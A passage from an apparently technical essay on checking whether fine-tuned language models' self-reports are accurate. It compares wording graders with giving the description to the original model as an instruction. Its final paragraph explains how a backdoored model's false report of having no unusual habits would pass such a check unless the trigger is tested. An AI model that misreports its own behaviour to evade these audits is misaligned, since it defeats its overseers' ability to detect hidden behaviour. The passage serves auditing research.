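But an optimised prompt would not necessarily state the rule that a fine-tuned model had learned from the same examples. The model might ignore minus signs, for instance, without the prompt showing it. Ryd raised this objection to optimising a prompt for Hot Square Capture. The method also depends on the second model being able to follow the rule once it is in words, and a description in words may not be enough for a skill such as chess. Optimised prompts can also accumulate unhelpful instructions that make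 them harder to interpret, so the researchers looked for ways to shorten them.

### Using a description as an instruction

Researchers can test a self-report in the same way, by giving the description to the original model as an instruction and comparing its behaviour with the fine-tuned model's. Hewitt and colleagues did this when they replaced Gemma's new words with Gemma's own descriptions of them. In Goel's study and *Introspection Adapters*, a language model instead compared the wording of each report with the intended description.

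Grading the wording can let vague reports through. In *Introspection Adapters*, the grader's instructions accept "I have issues with response length" as a match for a habit of giving very long answers, although the report doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. Suppose the original model writes 200 words on average and the fine-tuned one writes 600. Told only that it has issues with response length, the original might write 220 words. The share of the trained behaviour that comes back would be

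(220 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 5%

If the instruction were "give very long answers" and the original wrote 560 words, the share would be 90%. The wording grader would pass both reports, but only the second would help much in predicting the model's behavior.

The instruction check also works without the intended description, which a wording grader needs and an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't have. It needs only the fine-tuned model, the original and some test questions, so it could expose the adapters' false positives. If an adapter wrongly reports that a model plays down medical emergencies, an original model that follows this description will play them down, but the fine-tuned model won't.

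This check also treats unexpected but accurate reports more fairly. If a model trained on *tavoke* ignores minus signs, the rule "drop the sign, double, subtract 1" will reproduce its answers to negative inputs, but the intended rule will not. Treutlein and colleagues used a strict form of this check by running their models' definitions as code, but they compared the outputs with the true function's, not the models' own answers.

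The result depends on the model that reads the description. A description can pass without meaning anything to a person, as Gemma's synonym "lack" did. A true description can also fail because the original model can't carry it out. Giving the original model a rule known to be correct, as Liu and colleagues did with their classification rules, would show how much of a low score comes from this inability.

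The check covers only the questions the tester asks. If a model with a backdoor reports that it has no unusual habits, the original model, given that report as an instruction, will match it on every question without the trigger, and the false report will pass unless the tester includes the trigger.
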